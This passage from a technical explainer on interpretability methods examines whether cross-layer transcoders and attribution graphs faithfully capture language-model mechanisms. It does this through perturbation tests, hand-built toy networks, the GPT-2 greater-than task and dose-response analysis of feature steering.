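Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization explains the errors in size. In the original network, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream also increases the number the next layer divides it by, which limits the perturbation's growth. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the number recorded on the clean run, so a perturbation can grow from layer to layer. If this is right, some of the failure comes from making the graph linear and not from the transcoder's features. Recomputing the normalization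 after each perturbation would show how much, but the replacement model would no longer be the linear model the graph describes.

### Larger dictionaries are not more faithful

Larger dictionaries did not improve predictions in the perturbation test, even though a larger CLT reconstructs the MLP outputs more accurately and matches the original model's top token more often. CLTs of all sizes predicted the direction of the response about equally well, with signs of a slight decline in the largest dictionaries. Errors in the predicted magnitude over several layers were worse for larger dictionaries.

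As the dictionaries grew, the usual scores and mechanistic faithfulness moved in different directions. A better replacement score is therefore not good evidence that the replacement model now responds more like the original.

Narrower features may be part of the cause, but this is only a guess. Ameisen and colleagues looked at twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. A large set of narrow features can describe familiar activations very well and still respond oddly to a perturbed one.

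The researchers also ran the test with per-layer transcoders. The results were mixed, although Olah's argument about matching the network at every step suggests that these should be more faithful than a CLT. The per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the response about as accurately as the CLT did. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest per-layer models it accumulated slightly faster over several layers. The CLT's shortcuts may help here, even if they are incorrect, because a shorter path has fewer steps at which errors can build up. The per-layer version therefore loses some of its advantage when a circuit is long.

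### Why the case studies still worked

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their mostly successful case studies. They explain the difference partly by the case studies' much more lenient checks. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level", with reasonably good predictions a few layers after a perturbation and much worse ones many layers after it.

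A simple calculation shows how lenient a check of direction is. Suppose the two models' responses have a cosine similarity of $c$, and we measure both along a randomly chosen direction. The probability that the two measurements have the same sign is

$$1 - \frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

For a target chosen at random, the predicted sign is right about 80% of the time when $c$ is 0.8, and 67% when $c$ is 0.5. Researchers instead choose features with strong edges from the source, for which the sign should be right more often. A replacement model can therefore pass most checks of direction even after its overall response has become a poor match.

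In a case study, the perturbation propagates through all the layers of the original network, and the researcher uses the graph only to predict which features should rise or fall. In the whole-model comparison, the perturbation propagates through the replacement model, so that model's errors compound. The poor agreement after many layers is therefore a reason to distrust any quantitative prediction that depends on a long chain of features, but not a reason to reject the published circuits.

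### A pairwise test in an image generator

In 2026, Mazur and colleagues ran a similar pairwise test on the original FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into a picture in four steps. They ablated individual features and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The rest of the model could respond to each ablation, so even a prediction based on a direct edge could fail. This makes the test stricter than the one that produced the 0.72.

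Their sample is less convincing because the 86 graphs they validated were for features they had found interesting in an exploratory search, and they state that these targets are not an independent sample. The graphs for features that represent parts of the image were also quite incomplete. After pruning, other features accounted for only 46% of the target's input and errors for 30%, whereas in the graphs for text features, other features accounted for 84%. The researchers extended some of their analyses to two other image generators, and the graphs for one of them, SD3.5-medium, were less faithful than the rest.

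The same paper also tests a prediction drawn from many graphs. For 20 features of the image, Mazur and colleagues made a graph at each of the four steps. On average, the share of the attribution that came from the text fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Interventions on text features should therefore work in the early steps but not in the late ones. The researchers suppressed a group of "cat" features on 12 prompts, with three images each, and annotators judged the images without knowing the condition. Suppression during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppression during the last two steps removed it from none.

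The prediction was correct, but someone without any graphs could have made it, because earlier research had already found that image generators rely on the text mostly at the start of generation. The result supports the graphs as a description of when the text matters, but it is weaker evidence for the individual paths inside them.

### Picking the feature that will steer

One can also test a replacement model by checking whether its connections help predict the effects of an intervention. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, began with two CLT features that both seemed to represent "green" and were active when a model answered a question about the color of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

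The two features activated on similar texts and promoted similar words, but they connected to different later features. The feature that mattered connected to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other connected to features for hex codes, which represent colors as numbers in software. This suggested that inhibiting the second feature would change answers about hex codes. As predicted, when the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

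To find these connections, Goel and colleagues used a measure from the original circuit-tracing paper called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). For a source feature $i$ and a later feature $j$, it is

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} \, V_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight between the two features, ignoring attention, and the fraction is the source's average activation when the target is active. The fraction is necessary because many pairs of features have a large weight between them but are never active on the same text, so the weight has no effect.

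The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and repeated this with the candidates in different orders. A score of 0 means the correct feature always came first, 1 means it always came last, and random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

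| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Average normalized rank |
| --- | --- |
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |
| Chance level | 0.5 |

The downstream connections helped only slightly. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average position of 2.4, compared with 3 for random ranking. The scores in the first two rows are near chance partly because the researchers deliberately chose features that those descriptions could not easily separate.

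Ten groups is also a very small sample. If Opus ranked the candidates in each group at random, the average over ten groups would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12. The best score is only slightly further from 0.5. Repeating each group with the candidates in a different order reduces order effects but doesn't add new groups. The difference between conditions may be more reliable because they all use the same groups, but Goel and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

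Even a clear improvement would not show that the CLT's weights are right. Ameisen and colleagues warn that TWERA relies heavily on which features are active together, and that some extremely small weights have a high TWERA. Opus might have done just as well with a list of features that often occur alongside each candidate, without any weights. Adding that list as a fifth condition would be an easy test of this.

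### The missing audit

None of these tests is an independent audit. Shi and colleagues looked for a standalone study of the faithfulness of CLTs or attribution graphs for their September 2026 survey, similar to the audits of SAEs, and found none. Nobody appears to have published one by early December 2026. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cites the top-token match from the original paper.

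The closest recent work, *Circuit-Diff* (2026), tests the scores rather than the circuits. It used MEMIT, a method that changes a model's weights, to edit a single fact in a language model, and then applied a CLT trained before the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts. So the replacement score can reveal that a CLT no longer fits a computation that has changed, but a high score doesn't necessarily show that the CLT fits well. The experiment did not perturb any features to test whether it does.

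Shi and colleagues propose a more direct comparison. Researchers would build a second replacement model with random feature directions but equal reconstruction quality, and treat attention and error nodes identically in both. They would then compare how well the two models predict the effects of interventions that neither was fitted to. If the random version did equally well, little of the predictive success could be attributed to the learned features.

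A random transcoder would probably not do badly. In one audit of SAEs that the survey describes, dictionaries with frozen or nearly frozen random directions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The forced direct effects would help a random transcoder too. Independent researchers could run the comparison now, because transcoders for several open models are public and the circuit-tracer library can run the interventions.

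## Tests where the true mechanism is known

When an intervention on an ordinary language model fails, the graph may be wrong or the test may be bad, and researchers usually can't tell which. Success is ambiguous too, because a wrong graph can pass a lenient test. If researchers already know how a network works, they can check whether the replacement model found the right mechanism and, if it didn't, whether a particular intervention would have caught the mistake.

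Researchers can get a known answer by setting the weights of a small network by hand or by compiling a program into a transformer. The InterpBench models in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) began as compiled programs, so the correct circuit is known from the program. Researchers can also use a behavior that others have already traced neuron by neuron in a real model. Hand-built networks give the most certain answers, but they resemble language models the least.

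### A transcoder that memorized a data point

The network in Olah's toy model computes the absolute value of each entry of its input. This takes two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the basic setup, each input entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the right features, one for each ReLU.

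Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data. The network has no special mechanism for $p$, but the transcoder learned one:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This "datapoint feature" activates on $p$ and writes $p$. The ordinary features for the first three entries also shifted so that they no longer activated on $p$. All this happened when $p$ made up only 5% of the data.

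To illustrate the problem with invented weights, let $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$, so the datapoint feature's activation on $p$ is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. Let the shifted feature for the first entry be $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, with matching features for the other two entries.

| First three entries of the input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
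| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The transcoder is exactly right on $p$ and on inputs whose only nonzero entry is positive, which are common if the data are sparse. Slightly lowering the first entry of $p$ should affect only the first output, but in the transcoder all three outputs fall.

This kind of false memorization requires a repeated point in the transcoder's training data and a training objective that rewards sparse activations. Without the sparsity reward, handling $p$ with one feature instead of three would have no advantage. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity reward, and found that their product determined how much memorization occurred. The memorization score is the amount a feature writes along the direction of $p$, minus the most it writes to any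 one of the three entries. A feature that writes exactly $p$ scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while a feature for a single entry scores 0.

Both conditions hold for transcoders of language models, since ordinary text contains many repeated passages and nearly all transcoder training includes a sparsity penalty. Language models probably memorize some of these passages too, and in those cases a datapoint feature is correct. The feature's top activating texts look the same either way, so one can't tell from them whether the network memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

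### Matching derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare Jacobians during training. For the first three entries near $p$, with the invented weights above, they are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each output of the network depends only on its own input, whereas each output of the transcoder depends on all three inputs. Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences between the entries of their two Jacobians to the training loss. That sum is 27 for this transcoder and would be 0 with the correct features.

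Computing full Jacobians for a large model would be very expensive, but a random vector $v$ gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant $K$:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, K\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|^2$$

The product $Jv$ approximates how the output changes when the input moves slightly in the direction $v$, so Jacobian matching builds a small intervention test into training. In the toy model, it removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three entries stayed slightly rotated.

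A transcoder can pass this test without learning the true mechanism. It can learn features with large weights and very negative biases, which have large derivatives but are barely active and so add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active features helps. Superposition also makes a perfect match undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian should contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones that a good transcoder should ignore. Olah presents all of this as preliminary, and a single layer computing absolute values is much simpler than a language model.

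In real transcoders, most features seem to contribute almost nothing to the similarity between the Jacobians. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the features whose encoder and decoder directions both line up with a single MLP neuron. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B where the overall similarity was about 0.3, these features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. Some of the others may still describe real structure that the network spreads over many neurons, but the result makes it risky to assume that a readable feature corresponds to a step in the original computation.

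### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Olah's example concerns one layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a failure that involves several. The researchers hand-built a network with two MLP layers and no attention. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes "$a$ differs from $b$, and $c$ differs from $d$". The first layer has four neurons:

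$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer has one neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough features and enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features wrote the second layer's output directly. In simplified form, the CLT replaced the two-step circuit with this sum:

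$$i = \sum_{s,\,t \,=\, \pm 1} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

Each of the four terms recognizes one combination of inputs for which the answer is true. The trained CLT was messier, with eight active features, four of which detected pairs that did not differ and canceled unwanted output. Both versions are lookup tables that compute $i$ without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network does.

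One reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for an example. The simplified sum provides one. If $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, then $e = 2$ and the network gives $i = 1$, but all four terms of the sum are 0. The researchers agreed that testing predictions on unfamiliar inputs is useful, but replied that passing such a test would not prove faithfulness. Two programs could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn in school. They are right, but interventions on intermediate steps would still distinguish the two programs.

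Another objection was that a single layer can compute this function, so it is not a mistake for a CLT to use only one. The researchers answered that a CLT is meant to explain how the original network solves the task, and the original takes two steps. Their answer seems right if the circuit will be used to predict the effects of interventions.

### Which interventions reveal the missing step

For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, the network's values of $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. Suppose one feature is active in the simplified CLT and writes all three values, to the outputs of both layers. The table compares the one-step circuit's predictions with what the network does.

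| Intervention on the network | $i$ in the one-step circuit | $i$ in the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove everything the CLT feature writes | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only what it writes to the first layer | 1 | 0 |
| Set $e$ to 0 and change nothing else | 1 | 0 |

The wrong circuit passes the first test, which is the usual one. It would pass at any strength and on every input where the feature is active, because the feature predicts the output. More generally, steering whole features from a dictionary can't reveal an intermediate step that the dictionary leaves out.

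The second test contradicts the CLT only if the researcher states the prediction precisely. In the CLT, the feature writes $i$ directly to the second layer, so removing its first-layer output should not change $i$. In a case study, a researcher would more likely predict that suppressing the feature lowers the output, and a constrained patch that ended after the first layer would then look like a success.

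The third test is to intervene on $e$ itself, and the result directly contradicts the one-step circuit. This requires a way to find $e$ without the CLT. In the toy model, $e$ is a neuron with its own direction in the residual stream. In a language model, it could be a neuron, a feature from a per-layer transcoder, or a direction found by a separate method such as a probe. The researchers add that ablating a neuron is not enough to distinguish a two-step circuit from one feature that several layers build up together, because ablation would damage both. They recommend preventing the second layer from receiving what the first layer wrote. If the two layers are only adding to the same feature, the behavior should survive, but in the toy model it breaks.

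### Why training rewards the shortcut

The researchers blame the sparsity penalty. For their own transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a common form of this penalty, which is proportional to

$$\sum_j \tanh\left(k\, z_j\, \|W_{\text{dec},j}\|\right)$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $k$ is a constant. For a CLT, the norm $\|W_{\text{dec},j}\|$ covers the feature's decoder vectors for all layers, joined into one long vector. If the feature writes equally strongly to $N$ layers, the norm is only $\sqrt{N}$ times as large as for one layer.

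Suppose the quantity inside the tanh is 1 for a feature that writes to a single layer. The penalty for that feature is then tanh(1), or 0.76. Writing to four layers doubles the norm and raises the penalty to tanh(2), or 0.96. Four separate features, one in each layer, would have a total penalty of 3.05. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty, whereas each new feature in a later layer adds another 0.76, and the loss has no term that favors keeping the original steps in the CLT.

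The toy model is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the shortcut itself. An average of 1.25 of the network's five neurons are active across the 16 inputs. The CLT that the researchers analyzed in detail had about 2 active features, because they had tuned the penalty to give that number. Copying the network's neurons would have been sparser by a simple count, at least if the CLT had the bias terms needed to copy them. So the toy model shows that training can produce a shortcut, but not that the shortcut had the lowest possible penalty.

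The researchers' preferred fix is to add up the norms for the separate layers, so that a feature writing to four layers is penalized as much as four features. Someone who tried something similar while training CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that it barely changed how active features were distributed across layers. The tanh may be why. If the summed norms go inside it, the feature in the example gets a penalty of tanh(4), or 0.999, hardly more than 0.96 and far below 3.05. The penalty would have to apply a separate tanh to each layer's norm to close that gap.

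A form of Jacobian matching that compares how each layer's output depends on that layer's own input might also help. It would penalize the shortcut because $i$ changes when $e$ changes in the network, but the CLT has no second-layer feature that reads $e$. This is speculative, since Olah tested Jacobian matching only on a single layer.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

If the argument about the penalty is right, CLTs of real models should concentrate their features in the early layers. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with otherwise matching setups. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The researchers then made attribution graphs for 60 prompts on Gemma 2 2B. In the CLT graphs, nearly all the contribution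 to the top logit came from features in the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer transcoder graphs the contribution grew steadily with depth.

Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that the CLT is wrong. CLTs are supposed to represent a feature once, at the layer where it first appears, even if later layers keep strengthening it. So even a perfectly faithful CLT would favor early layers to some extent. The Gemma comparison is also limited because different teams trained the two dictionaries.

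Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related pattern in two open CLTs. The more closely a feature matched a single neuron, the smaller the share of its output it wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They consider this a preliminary sign that the connections across layers are unfaithful. Faithful connections could also produce this pattern, because a feature that several layers really compute together would match no single neuron and would need to write to several layers.

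The most concrete case concerns the MIT License, a standard software license that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. Per-layer transcoders suggest that features for words about selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs work together to cause this prediction. The CLT's graph also has features for "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the first two layers, so in this graph the model appears to have simply memorized the phrase. The researchers could not find a CLT counterpart to the verb-list features.

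They gave three reasons to think these features are real. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Steering them with a factor of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling". The same steering also changed verb forms in a made-up license, which the model can't have memorized.

The steering is less convincing than it sounds because the two features, like a late "say Austin" feature, can change the next word directly. They are in layers 22 and 25 of a model whose last layer is 25. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right here and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. When a reader remarked that the example shows only that a CLT missed a feature in one case, they replied that the loss encourages exactly such misses. One example supports the claim that these misses happen, but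 doesn't show how often. A better test of which graph is correct would be to block the supposed verb-list information before the final layers, using a direction found without either dictionary.

### A language model with known neurons

Toy models may be too simple to show how well transcoders recover real features. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) therefore introduces a small five-layer language model with readable neurons, trained on TinyStories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute to the output for any token. The output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which fits the assumption behind transcoders.

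The researchers trained a transcoder on the middle layer with as many features as there were neurons, and as many active at once. They matched each neuron's output vector with the closest decoder direction, and the average cosine similarity was 0.709. An SAE trained on the same outputs reached 0.465. This supports the view that training a model to imitate a computation recovers the computation's parts better than training it to reconstruct the outputs.

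But 0.709 is low for a transcoder whose normalized reconstruction error was only 0.01 and whose architecture could have represented the MLP exactly. An ablation could succeed despite the rough match, as in the invented example of the Texas direction. Removing a learned feature at full strength would take away about 71% of the neuron's contribution and add a change of about the same size in an unrelated direction. Korznikov and colleagues did not compare interventions on learned features with interventions on the matching neurons, although their released models would make this easy.

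### The greater-than task

GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien used interventions to work out much of the mechanism. Attention heads carry the starting year to the end of the sentence. Neurons in late MLPs, especially in layer 10, then raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

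Dunefsky and colleagues used this task in 2024 to check ordinary transcoders. They traced a single prompt and found features in the layer-10 MLP that received their input through the second attention head of layer 9, which agreed with the earlier study. They then looked at 100 prompts, one for each two-digit starting year. The layer-10 features whose activations varied most across these prompts had strong connections to features for two-digit numbers, even though only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The layer-10 features responded to certain ranges of years and promoted the years that followed.

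The researchers also tested whether a few features were enough. They replaced the layer-10 MLP with the transcoder, kept only the $k$ features that varied most, and set the rest to zero. They did the same with the MLP's own neurons. For any $k$ below 24, the features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. The researchers suggest this may be because the feature seemed to promote all years about equally, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an equal boost leaves the years' relative probabilities unchanged. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

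Because the features acted inside the transcoder, this experiment shows only that the transcoder can replace the layer on this task using few features. The better evidence for the circuit is that it matches a mechanism other researchers had found by intervening on the original network.

A CLT gave less clear-cut results. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained one with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then measured how strongly the most influential features promoted each possible final year, for every possible starting year.

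| Feature | What it promotes | Dependence on the starting year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 425104 | Years above 12, most strongly above 60 | Almost none |
| 461858 | Years from about 10 to 30 | Active only for starting years 6 to 14 |
| 349410 | Years around 11 | Active only for starting year 11 |
| 402486 | Low years, the opposite of what the task needs | Active only for starting years below 27 |
| 399423 | Even years | Active for odd starting years |

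The CLT recovered features that promote large numbers, and several of them also activate before large numbers in other kinds of text. But it mostly missed the comparison between the start and end years. For example, feature 425104 would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Features that respond to the start year often cover such a narrow range that Goodfire compares them to special-case lookups. Part of the problem may be that the researchers used a single prompt to choose which features to examine, whereas the 2023 study combined results from many prompts.

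The features' locations may point to another shortcut that skips a step. All nine features Goodfire describes appear to be in layers 7 to 9, but layer 10 had an important role in both the 2023 study and the ordinary transcoders. A CLT feature in layer 8 can write layer 10's output directly. The layer estimate assumes that feature numbers run through the layers in order, with 49,152 per layer, which fits the one feature whose layer Goodfire gives. The pattern is only a hint, because Goodfire chose the nine features by hand.

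Goodfire reports no interventions and counts it as an advantage that the CLT found relevant structure without the original study's laborious experiments. To measure what a feature promotes, Goodfire adds up the feature's decoder vectors and multiplies the sum by each token's output direction. This describes the CLT, so it can't show whether the CLT is wrong. A simple check would be to ablate feature 425104 in the original GPT-2. According to Goodfire's measurements, the effect on the final year should be almost the same whether the war began in 1711 or 1790. Intervening on the known layer-10 neurons would then show whether the CLT had skipped a step that the network needs.

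Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with a known mechanism for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had already traced the calculation to 28 neurons in one MLP that write to a small subspace of the residual stream. Most of the transcoder features that wrote to this subspace matched one of those neurons, and ablating their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. A weaker group wrote to the same subspace without closely matching a neuron. Ablating these features had no strong effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them a byproduct of training the transcoder. An attribution graph would probably have shown both groups contributing to the answer.

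## Dose-response tests: how the effect changes with the strength of the intervention

In the acronym study, reversing the "say _A" supernode with a steering factor of −1 barely affected the answer "DAG", but a factor of −5 did affect it. A researcher's decision to keep "say _A" in the circuit could therefore depend on which strength they tried. For most of the interventions described so far, researchers either tried one strength or tried several and reported one. A dose-response curve, which plots the effect at every strength tested, can help separate parts of a circuit that the network normally relies on from parts that matter only under unusually strong interventions.

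### Units of dose

A steering factor of −1 subtracts twice a feature's contribution, and a factor of −5 subtracts six times the contribution. If the effect is proportional to the change, it should be three times as large at −5 as at −1.

Steering factors are convenient, but they are relative to the feature's activation on one prompt. The same factor is a weak push for a barely active feature and a strong push for a very active one. Other units avoid this problem but have weaknesses of their own:

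| Unit | What one unit of dose means | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation on the prompt | The feature's current contribution | Undefined for an inactive feature |
| Typical or maximum activation | For example, the 75th percentile of the feature's nonzero activations | Depends on the texts used to measure it |
| Standard deviation | The usual variation along the feature's direction across a set of prompts | Very small if the prompts are alike |
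| Share of residual-stream length | A fixed fraction of the length of the vector being changed | Ignores how active the feature normally gets |

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on the prompt and a maximum of 10 on ordinary text, its decoder direction has length 1, and the residual stream has length 100. Multiplying the activation by −5 sets it to −20, well outside its natural range of 0 to 10, and so subtracts 24 units along the decoder direction. This change is six times the feature's current contribution, 2.4 times its maximum contribution, and 24% of the length of the residual stream. Only factors between 0 and 2.5 keep the activation within its natural range.

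Raw coefficients are hard to compare across models because the length of the residual stream differs. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used coefficients of up to 1,000 in Qwen3-1.7B, 400 in Gemma-2-2B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. They based these limits on the mean length of the residual stream, which was about 1,577, 772 and 35, respectively. The largest doses were therefore 63%, 52% and 29% of the mean length, so the highest and lowest differed about twofold on this scale, compared with 100-fold in raw coefficients. Length also varies between tokens. In Qwen, it averaged only about 840 on the tokens the model generated, so a coefficient of 1,000 added a vector longer than the average residual-stream vector at those tokens.

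### What a curve adds to one successful setting

An attribution graph implies a prediction for every dose. In the invented chain A → B → C, A has an activation of 4, B has 5 and C has 9. If B's threshold is zero, steering A should have these effects:

| Steering factor for A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 (no intervention) | 5 | 9 |
| 0 (ablation) | 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
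| −5 | 0 | 1.5 |

C should rise when A is increased. General damage to the network could lower C whichever way A is changed, so testing both directions helps rule it out. The effect should also level off at −1.5, where B reaches zero. If C keeps falling between −1.5 and −5, either A affects C by a route the graph omits or the original network keeps responding after B stops. A researcher who tested only −5 would see C fall, as predicted, and miss the error.

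At high doses, the model may also stop doing the task. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering A Case Study in Mitigating Social Biases* gives an example with a feature for gender. Without steering, the model's answer used both "he" and "she". At a steering factor of 5, the answer discussed gender in nursing, and at 12 it discussed gender in education.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with an SAE feature they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer", based on the texts that activated it most. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature at a coefficient of 1,000 reduced this rate to zero, although one would expect it to rise. At 500, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. When a similar feature in Gemma was steered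 at −200, the model replaced its disclaimers with a collective "we" voice, and the text passed every coherence check.

Another Qwen feature had a steadily increasing effect. A third feature's effect appeared to rise and then fall, but the fall was due to the text breaking down. Common automatic checks, which test for repeated loops and abnormal lengths, would have missed much of this damage. They detected no degeneration at some settings where the variety of words had dropped to a third of normal. So a claim that steered text "remained fluent" is weak evidence if it rests on such checks alone.

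The dose at which behaviour changes also depends on how many other features have decoder directions close to the feature's own. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares two SAE features that can make a model refuse. The one with many such neighbours causes refusal at a much smaller coefficient than the one with few. The paper argues that this happens because steering is never perfectly targeted. If so, a low threshold doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is important to the behaviour, since some of the effect may come from its neighbours.

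### Do the reasons for overcompensating suffice?

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering factors as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They steered features negatively, and often added inactive features at activations well above those features' typical values. They suspect that such strong interventions were necessary because they captured the mechanism only partially, even where the features played the role shown in the graph. Constrained patching contributes by leaving out whatever a CLT feature writes after the chosen range of layers. Several similar features may also share one role, and a supernode may omit some of them.

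A simple calculation shows how much would have to be missing. If the chosen features carry a share $s$ of the mechanism's contribution, the factor needed to cancel the whole contribution is

$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

A factor of −1 would cancel the whole contribution if the features carried half of it, and −5 would if they carried a sixth. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, which seems far too small to account for five sixths of a typical mechanism. Layers and features left out of the intervention could account for the rest. Extending the patching range and adding similar features to the supernode would test this. If the explanation is right, the required factor should move towards that of ordinary ablation as the intervention becomes more complete.

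The researchers give a more specific explanation for "say _A". This supernode contains only one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and it affects the answer indirectly, through "say DA". If all these features had equally strong outgoing edges, reversing the six "say D_" features would subtract 12 units of contribution, while steering "say _A" at −5 would subtract only 6, which makes −5 seem less extreme.

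But the graph already contains the number of features and the strength of their edges. If these properties explain the weak effect at −1, the graph should have predicted it. Comparing the predicted and measured effects at −1 would therefore be a better test than raising the dose until the answer changes.

Ablation may also leave the answer unchanged simply because the feature supplies only part of the answer's lead. Suppose the correct answer leads its only rival by 4 logits, and the feature supplies 1 of them. Ablating the feature lowers the answer's probability from 98% to 95%. This drop may match the graph exactly, but the model still gives the same answer. If the effect stays proportional, the two answers become equally likely when the feature is multiplied by −3. The probability curve appears to have a threshold even though the logits change linearly. Plotting logits as well as answers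 avoids this confusion and, in cases like this one, makes a large dose unnecessary.

### What the best dose hides

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, searched over intervention strengths to test why models fail in some languages. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, along with CLTs for those models. One task was to complete "The opposite of 'men' is". When a model got this wrong, the group of "men and women" features was usually weak or missing in the graph, while another group seemed to copy "men" from the prompt.

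The researchers added the useful group's vectors, multiplied by a coefficient between 1 and 30, and the copying group's vectors, multiplied by a coefficient between −30 and −1. They searched for the coefficients that worked best and report that the combination consistently corrected the model's errors. This supports the claim that these features can produce the right answer, but it is less clear that their weakness caused the original error.

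If the researchers tried every pair of whole numbers, the correction had 900 chances to work on each prompt. The results would not distinguish a correction that works at one setting, which would suggest a lucky combination, from one that works at 600, which would suggest a robust effect. The best setting alone also does not show whether the answer improved gradually, whether it got worse again at higher doses, or whether any successful dose was within the features' natural range.

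Very large positive doses are also a problem because the added vector makes up more of the residual stream as the coefficient grows, and normalization shrinks everything else. Near the end of the network, the output then depends mostly on which word the added vector promotes. A group of features that promotes "women" may produce "women" at a high enough dose even if something went wrong earlier in the network.

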